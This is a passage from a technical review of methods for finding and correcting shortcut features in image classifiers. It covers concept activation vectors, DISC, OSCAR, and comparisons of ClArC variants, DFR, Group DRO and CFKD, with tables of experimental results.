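A person who can name an artifact might not need to label any images of it. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) computes CAVs from text with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP can score how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a band-aid". But its activations are unrelated to those of the network that needs correcting, so one can't simply transfer a CAV from CLIP to that network.

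Instead, they collect about 1,000 ordinary images, half of which match the phrase best and half of which match it worst. They then look for a vector **v** in the target network whose cosine with each image's activations equals CLIP's score for that image. The two models' cosines have different averages and spreads, so they first rescale CLIP's scores:

score′ = σ_target · (score − μ_CLIP) / σ_CLIP + μ_target.

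Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosines in each model. Huang and colleagues tested the resulting CAVs on 468 visual concepts by using them to separate images with the concept from images without it. For ResNet-18, ordinary CAVs were 68.9% accurate. The text-based ones reached 67.2% without rescaling, 74.9% with it and 77.5% with two further refinements. All of these CAVs used ten labeled images with the concept and ten without, so the figures don't show how well text works alone.

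Huang and colleagues used the CAVs to improve networks without labeled images, but they didn't remove a named artifact. They retrained the last layer, giving more weight to training images that strongly showed a concept typical of their class. This raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 0.68 percentage points.

Such a CAV may be less suitable for correction. The test measures only detection, and the method fits **v** to predict a score from the activations, so its direction may be off in the same way as a classifier-CAV's. One could try using CLIP's scores instead of yes-or-no labels in the pattern-CAV formula, which also works for continuous values. Both approaches require CLIP to recognize the artifact. It probably recognizes band-aids, but it may not recognize a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels.

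### Searching a bank of concepts

DISC, the method in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), searches for the artifact in a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed" and "stripes", so the user doesn't have to name it. Each concept has 200 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. DISC uses an SVM to compute one CAV per concept from these pictures.

DISC first clusters the training images of each class and combines clusters from different classes into several subsets. For each subset, it computes how training on those images alone would change the last layer, and scores each concept by how far this change points along the concept's CAV. A concept is suspicious if its score varies a lot between subsets. Suppose "bed" scores 4 for indoor photographs of cats and dogs and 0 for outdoor ones, while "cat shape" scores 2 for both. The variance is 4 for "bed" and 0 for "cat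 shape", so DISC picks out "bed". It then blends pictures of beds into the dog images and keeps the label "dog", which makes beds less useful for recognizing cats.

The reasoning holds only if valid features are equally useful in all subsets. Whiskers might not be, because they are visible in close-ups but not from a distance. The training data must also include some cats without beds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat lay on a bed, it would be impossible to tell cat features from bed features.

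A concept bank doesn't have to contain the exact artifact. For skin images with rulers, DISC's top concepts included "stripes", which resemble a ruler's markings. When Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the bank, DISC selected "bedrooms" and "fireplace" for cats instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2%. Removing "bamboo" and "forest" in the Waterbirds test lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.9%.

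On skin lesions with seven shortcuts, DISC raised the AUROC from 36.4% to 55.1%, while the best competing method reached 45.5%. Random guessing gives 50%, so the network was still barely useful. The user also has to choose which categories of concepts make sense for a dataset. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues gave extra weight to the minority groups, which requires group labels.

DISC repeats the search and the blending throughout training, so it isn't a post-hoc correction. One variant was closer to a post-hoc correction because it identified the suspicious concepts only once, in an already trained network. It did worse than the full method. On the skin lesions and a set of satellite images, it reduced the strongest shortcuts but sometimes made others worse, similar to the trade-offs described in the previous section.

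### Testing one suspected attribute

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit called OSCAR for features that people can't see or outline, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. The audit compares the network under test with two others, one trained on the same task with balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute.

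OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, for example a grid, and ranks the regions by their average attribution in each network. Taking each region's median rank over all test images gives one ranking per network. OSCAR then removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and correlates the remainders. A high correlation means the tested network relies more than the balanced network does on the regions that reveal the attribute. Multiplying the remainders region by region shows where they agree.

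Achara and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays in which the patient's sex almost always matched the diagnosis, with 4,975 images in each large group and 25 in each small one. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 and fell toward zero as the researchers balanced the training data. In celebrity portraits, where gender was the shortcut for hair color, the correlations started between 0.85 and 0.97 and eventually became negative.

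For chest X-rays in a ResNet-50, a linear classifier could read the patient's sex from the activations of the biased and balanced networks almost equally well (AUROC 0.924 and 0.909), although the networks' worst-group accuracies differed greatly. Finding a concept activation vector (CAV) for a feature therefore doesn't show that the network relies on that feature.

OSCAR needs the suspected attribute's label for every training image, which is more than a CAV needs, but it doesn't need outlines. Its regions must also show roughly the same body part or facial feature in every image. It needs enough minority samples to train the balanced network, and for the portraits, only 1,374 blond men were available for that network's training set. Somebody who can train a good balanced network may prefer to use it instead of correcting the biased one. The audit is more useful for finding out what a network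 already in use relies on, and where. Achara and colleagues also report that weakening the identified regions at test time can raise worst-group accuracy.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut nobody suspects. OSCAR and text-based CAVs don't solve this problem, because the user must already suspect a shortcut to use them. DISC can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but only one that resembles a concept in its bank. SpRAy and CRP don't need a list of candidates, so they have the best chance of finding something unexpected, as SpRAy did with the black bar in the tissue images.

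These methods can still miss shortcuts. In the hand X-rays, Pahde and colleagues used CRP to find that networks relied on the letter "L", which radiologists place next to the hand to mark the side of the body. No SpRAy cluster corresponded to this shortcut, so someone who ran only SpRAy could have concluded that the networks were sound.

Seeing the letter in a heatmap didn't explain why the model used it either, since a marker for the left hand has no obvious connection with age. The dataset's images had been scaled to make all hands about the same size, which made the letter larger next to a small child's hand. A shortcut without an outline, such as raised brightness, would be even harder to recognize. For a channel that responds to brightness, CRP shows a collection of bright X-rays, and a person may notice only the hands.

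## How the methods compare in experiments

Two studies tested several of these corrections on the same networks. RR-ClArC did best in the study by Dreyer and colleagues, which used large datasets and mostly planted artifacts. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) did best in the study by Delzer and Bender, which used small datasets with very few counterexamples to the shortcut. In both studies, the researchers had helped develop the method that did best.

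### Large datasets with planted artifacts

Dreyer and colleagues corrected VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on four datasets. They added shortcuts to three of the datasets by brightening 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups, hiding a message in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, and pasting a timestamp onto half of the tench photographs in ImageNet. The shortcut in CelebA occurs naturally. Only 6% of the blond people wear a shirt collar, so a collar makes the networks less likely to predict blond hair.

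Every network, including the uncorrected one, had ten more training passes. P-ClArC requires no training, so its network had ten ordinary passes before the projection was added. The table gives clean test accuracy, then biased test accuracy, in percent.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
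| ResNet-18, brightness | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| VGG-16, hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hidden message | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
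| VGG-16, timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| VGG-16, collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, collar | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and artifact, and tied with P-ClArC for the timestamp in VGG-16. It led clearly only on the unlocalized artifacts, brightness and the hidden message, where it beat the next best method by 2.8 to 16.1 percentage points in five of six cases. It never led by more than 2 points on the timestamp or the collar.

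Leads that small could be due to chance. The standard errors of the biased accuracies are about 0.7 points for the timestamp and up to 3.3 points for the collars. For the X-rays and skin images, the standard errors match those expected from the number of test images alone, so they don't seem to include the variation between repeated training runs.

RRR was unlikely to work on the unlocalized artifacts, because Dreyer and colleagues gave it masks that covered the whole image. For the X-rays in VGG-16, the best penalty strength on the validation images was only 0.05, which was too weak to change the accuracies. RRR did much better on the collars, even though Dreyer and colleagues made those masks by applying a threshold to the CAV's heatmaps instead of drawing them by hand. In VGG-16, it reached 91.2% on the collars, compared with 92.6% for RR-ClArC.

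On the timestamp, RRR reached only 49.6% accuracy in VGG-16, 13 points less than RR-ClArC, even though the exact masks should have favored RRR. RRR was the least accurate correction but reduced the share of attribution on the timestamp the most, from 19.6% to 6.8%. RR-ClArC reduced it to 8.7%, while P-ClArC matched RR-ClArC's accuracy with 15.9% of the attribution still on the timestamp.

P-ClArC was the least reliable method, giving lower biased accuracy than no correction in four of the 12 cases. Its worst failure was on the hidden message in EfficientNet-B0, where clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7%, probably because the projection removed features the head needed and the head was not retrained to adapt. For the X-rays in VGG-16, however, P-ClArC came within 0.3 points of RR-ClArC without any penalty to tune. A-ClArC, which retrains the head, raised biased accuracy in all 12 cases.

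RR-ClArC also lowered clean accuracy, by 3.3 to 5.5 points in four of the 12 cases and by less than 2 points in the other eight.

Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how common the artifact is where people use the network. If a share *q* of the images contains it, overall accuracy changes by

*q* · (gain on biased images) − (1 − *q*) · (loss on clean images).

For the hidden message in EfficientNet-B0, the correction adds 12.7 points of accuracy on images with the message and loses 5.5 on images without it, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 30% of images contain the message. For brightness in ResNet-18, the gain is 27.9 points and the loss 4.0, which lowers the threshold to 12.5%. Both thresholds apply when the artifact is equally common in every class, as in the tests with planted artifacts. If the artifact still appears mostly in its usual class, the shortcut helps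 the uncorrected network and the threshold is higher.

### Training time

On VGG-16, one pass through the training data took about 20% longer with RR-ClArC than with ordinary fine-tuning and about 73% longer with RRR, averaged over the four datasets. The increase for RR-ClArC ranged from 2% for the X-rays to 67% for the portraits.

RRR was far slower than RR-ClArC on EfficientNet-B0. One pass through the skin images took 105 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 108 with RR-ClArC and 1,383 with RRR. Dreyer and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weight update, which requires differentiating the input gradient. Ten passes take 18 minutes with RR-ClArC and almost four hours with RRR. Dreyer and colleagues list 22 penalty strengths for each method, and trying them all on this network would take less than seven hours with RR-ClArC and about three and a half days with RRR.

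### Small datasets with few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested how corrections perform when data are scarce and the shortcut almost always works. They used the five datasets on which they had tested SpRAy. Four of these have a version with one rare group and a version with two, and each rare group has only eight training images and two validation images. They used the fifth, the follicle dataset of 1,507 images, unchanged, which makes nine settings in total. In each setting, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights.

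They tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC but neither A-ClArC nor RRR. They left out A-ClArC because they consider it almost identical to P-ClArC, and because a shortcut such as gender has no natural "with" and "without". But Dreyer and colleagues found that A-ClArC and P-ClArC performed very differently, so the results for P-ClArC don't carry over to A-ClArC. RRR would have been easy to test on the watermark because it is always in the lower right corner.

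The study compares the two ClArC methods with three other corrections. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains the last layer on groups of equal size. Where the smallest group has eight images, the balanced set has only 32. The follicle dataset allows 93 images per group, or 372 in total.

Group DRO uses all the training images and can change every layer. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, so that later training steps concentrate on them. It also adds *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant. With groups of 8 and 392 images, the smaller group's added term is seven times the larger group's. Because a network can lower the smaller group's loss by memorizing its eight images, Delzer and Bender also used strong weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

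CFKD adds altered images to the rare groups. It uses images that change the network's answer but not that of the *teacher*, the person or second network that judges them. In the fish example, these would be images of other fish with an added timestamp. If the method keeps one for each of the 490 images of other fish without a timestamp, the group of other fish with a timestamp grows from 10 images to 500. The method can therefore work even if a rare group is empty at the start, when DFR and Group DRO have no images from that group to balance.

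The generator alters an image by following the gradient of a smoothed copy of the network, and a diffusion model trained on the same biased images keeps the result realistic. The generator avoids directions it has already used, so that each altered version of an image changes something different. CFKD discards the altered images whose true class has changed, then trains the network's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

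The table gives average group accuracy (AGA), then worst group accuracy (WGA), in percent. All methods that need artifact labels were given the true ones.

| Shortcut and rare groups | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, two | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Brightness, one | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
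| Watermark, two | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Watermark, one | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Gender, two | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Gender, one | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
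| Color cast, two | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Color cast, one | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicle size | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest AGA in six of the nine settings. RR-ClArC was first in two and second in five, but last in the color-cast setting with one rare group. Only P-ClArC and Group DRO improved AGA in all nine. Mean AGA across the nine settings rose from 64.7% to 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD.

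The differences are smaller for the worst groups. P-ClArC loses its advantage over Group DRO, with an average WGA of 47.9% compared with 48.4%. CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC shrinks from five points to three (63.4% compared with 60.5%). Delzer and Bender chose their models by AGA, so they treat it as the main measure.

The two measures can also hide errors in the large groups. For brightness with two rare groups, Group DRO raised WGA from 1.8% to 50.3%, but its AGA of 61.3% means that the two best groups averaged at most about 72%. The uncorrected network had classified its large groups almost perfectly. Delzer and Bender plotted the network's prediction for every combination of square and background brightness. The plots confirm that Group DRO made errors in the large groups, and they show that its decision boundary was irregular. Both ClArC methods corrected the predictions for many rare images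 without reducing accuracy on the common ones.

### Why DFR changed so little

DFR barely improved most networks because they had already memorized the images it uses for retraining. If a network with two classes assigns a probability of 0.999 to the correct one, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is only 0.001 in size, compared with 0.5 when both classes get equal probability. Retraining therefore hardly changes the last layer, even though the network fails on new images from the same group.

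Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would start from the same network and data, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR. The follicle results support their explanation, since the uncorrected network classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly there and DFR raised AGA by 10.2 points. The larger number of images per group probably helped too.

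Group DRO had a similar problem because it also began with a network whose training loss was close to zero. It often needed several hundred passes, and sometimes more than a thousand, to reach its best validation result. With 800 training images, even the longest runs took less than two hours.

### How much of CFKD's lead comes from its teacher

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data. CFKD therefore got feedback from a model that had already learned the correct rule, while the other methods had only artifact labels for the biased data. The comparison is fair if a human expert would judge the altered images as well as that network did. This is plausible for recognizing a smile but less certain for identifying breast cancer in a computer-generated tissue image.

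The researchers also knew CFKD unusually well. Bender was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced it, and Delzer coauthored a later paper on the method. However, they searched extensively for good settings only for the ClArC methods, because generating the images for CFKD takes too much computation.

CFKD failed on the color cast with one rare group, where AGA stayed at 75.4% and WGA fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. The generated tissue images looked plausible to them, but no true labels exist for them, so only a pathologist could have told whether the generator or the teacher was at fault. With P-ClArC, one can at least check the CAV against inserted artifacts, if it is possible to insert them.

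### Results with SpRAy labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with artifact labels from SpRAy in the five settings where those labels were good enough to use. CFKD needs no such labels, so its results stay the same. The table again gives AGA, then WGA.

| Shortcut and rare groups | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, two | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
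| Brightness, one | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Watermark, two | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Color cast, one | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicle size | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

P-ClArC still improved AGA in every setting, but its WGA for the color cast fell to 32.2%, ten points below the uncorrected network's. RR-ClArC lost 11.7 points of AGA on the watermark and 11 on the follicles, where it did worse than no correction. SpRAy's errors can explain only part of these losses, because P-ClArC also depends on a CAV computed from SpRAy's labels, and its AGA fell by just 1.3 points on the watermark and rose on the follicles.

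The brightness results show roughly how much chance affects the whole comparison. SpRAy's labels for brightness were almost perfect, so using them should hardly have changed the results. Yet RR-ClArC's AGA rose by 7.2 points with two rare groups, and P-ClArC's fell by 9 points with one. Many of the differences between methods in the earlier table are smaller than these changes. CFKD's lead of 14.9 points for brightness with two rare groups is probably real, but its lead of 1.2 points over DFR on the follicles means little.

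### Choosing a model with two validation images per rare group

Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to how they had to choose among corrected networks. They tried many settings for each ClArC method and kept the network with the highest AGA on the validation images. In the versions with two rare groups, that score depends heavily on four images.

If a mediocre correction lets the network classify half of all rare images correctly, it has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of getting all four right. P-ClArC's search covered 13 positions in the network, two classes for computing the CAV, two types of CAV and three ways of summarizing the activations, which makes 156 combinations. If all of them were this mediocre and their errors were independent, about ten would still get all four right. A good correction that classifies 90% of rare images correctly has a 34% chance of getting at least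 one of the four wrong, and would then rank below a mediocre one that got them all right by chance. These figures are only illustrative, because the errors of real networks overlap.

In several experiments, validation led to the wrong choice. For gender with one rare group, P-ClArC did best on the test images when the projection came after layer 6, but validation pointed to layer 1. For RR-ClArC on the watermark with SpRAy labels, the network ranked 12th in validation would have had about the same test AGA as the best network with true labels. So the SpRAy labels produced a usable CAV, but the mislabeled validation images led to the wrong choice of network.

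Adding validation images makes measured group accuracy more precise, but only slowly. If a network's true accuracy in a group is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 28 points with 2 images, 12 points with 12 images and 5 points with 64. The smallest follicle group has about 12 validation images. On this dataset, P-ClArC still ended up with a classifier-CAV and a test AGA of 76.6%, although a pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%.

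RR-ClArC is the hardest to tune because it has the most settings. It has all of P-ClArC's settings plus the penalty's strength and form, and small changes in them could drastically change the result. The best values for one dataset often failed on another, even when the two datasets differed only in their number of rare groups. Each attempt also took longer with RR-ClArC, which sometimes needed more than 200 passes, while P-ClArC never needed more than 25 and usually finished within two minutes. DFR and Group DRO have few settings to tune, so there are fewer chances to pick a network that scored well by luck.

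CFKD avoids the problem by using a different score, *feedback accuracy*, which is the share of altered images that the teacher agrees have really changed class. A network that relies on the timestamp gets a low score, because adding a timestamp is enough to change its answer. The score requires no artifact labels and uses altered versions of all the images, but it depends on the teacher and the generator.

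### DFR and Group DRO with more minority data

DFR and Group DRO do much better when the rare groups are larger. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested both on standard benchmarks, mostly with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives WGA, averaged over three to five runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| Birds, background and watermark | 66.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% |
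| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA, hair color | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Cats and dogs, four shortcuts | 0.0% | 34.4% | 43.6% |

The CelebA row is the closest match to Delzer and Bender's experiments, because both studies use hair color as the task and gender as the shortcut. DFR raised WGA by 45 points in the CelebA row, but only by 1.2 points in Delzer and Bender's version with one rare group. The CelebA experiment differed in using a pretrained ResNet-50, a far larger dataset, and validation images with group labels for DFR, which reused memorized training images in Delzer and Bender's study. DFR also beat Group DRO in all five rows, whereas Group DRO had the higher average in Delzer and Bender's study. On Spawrious, another benchmark, DFR was ahead in one version and Group DRO in the other.

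In the cats-and-dogs experiment, the worst groups are nearly empty even though there are 8,000 training images. Each of the four shortcuts misleads in 5% of the images. All four mislead together in a fraction 0.05⁴ of them, or 0.05 images on average, so the training set almost certainly contains no such image. The network was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments. A network trained on images with all four shortcuts randomized reached 70.9%, so the task alone does not explain the low scores of DFR and Group DRO.

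*Peel, Don't Whack* proposes a competing method and uses one optimizer for every method, so better-tuned versions of DFR and Group DRO might score higher. Its results show that Delzer and Bender's low ranking of DFR doesn't extend to larger datasets. But it doesn't test any of the ClArC methods, so it doesn't show whether DFR would beat RR-ClArC on those datasets.

### Where the two ClArC studies disagree

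The results differ most for P-ClArC, which failed badly in some of Dreyer and colleagues' tests but improved AGA in every setting Delzer and Bender tested. The choice of network explains part of the difference. Delzer and Bender used only ResNet-18, and in this network P-ClArC also raised biased accuracy on all four of Dreyer and colleagues' datasets. Three of its four failures were in EfficientNet-B0 and the other was in VGG-16.

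The procedures also differed. Delzer and Bender trained the head after inserting the projection, so it could adapt to the altered activations, while Dreyer and colleagues inserted the projection after training had finished. Delzer and Bender also tried every layer and kept the one that did best on the validation images, while Dreyer and colleagues tried only one. Even with few rare images in the validation set, that selection would rule out a network whose overall accuracy had collapsed. The published results don't separate these explanations, but they suggest that it's worth trying another layer or briefly fine-tuning the head before giving up on P-ClArC.

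RR-ClArC was reliable for Dreyer and colleagues but unstable for Delzer and Bender, which is consistent with the difference in how much data they had. Dreyer and colleagues tuned little besides the penalty's strength, using more than 1,000 validation images even for the X-rays, their smallest dataset with a planted artifact. For the timestamp artifact, they could compute the CAV from about 570 tench images with the timestamp and as many without it. Delzer and Bender had only eight images in one of the two groups used to compute the CAV, and they tuned several more settings on far fewer validation images.

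For ResNet-18, both studies found that RR-ClArC performed better than P-ClArC on average. The mean of clean and biased accuracy, averaged over Dreyer and colleagues' four datasets, was 74.6% with RR-ClArC, 69.5% with P-ClArC and 66.8% without correction. In Delzer and Bender's nine settings with true labels, RR-ClArC's AGA was on average 3.7 points higher than P-ClArC's, and higher in every setting except the color cast with one rare group.
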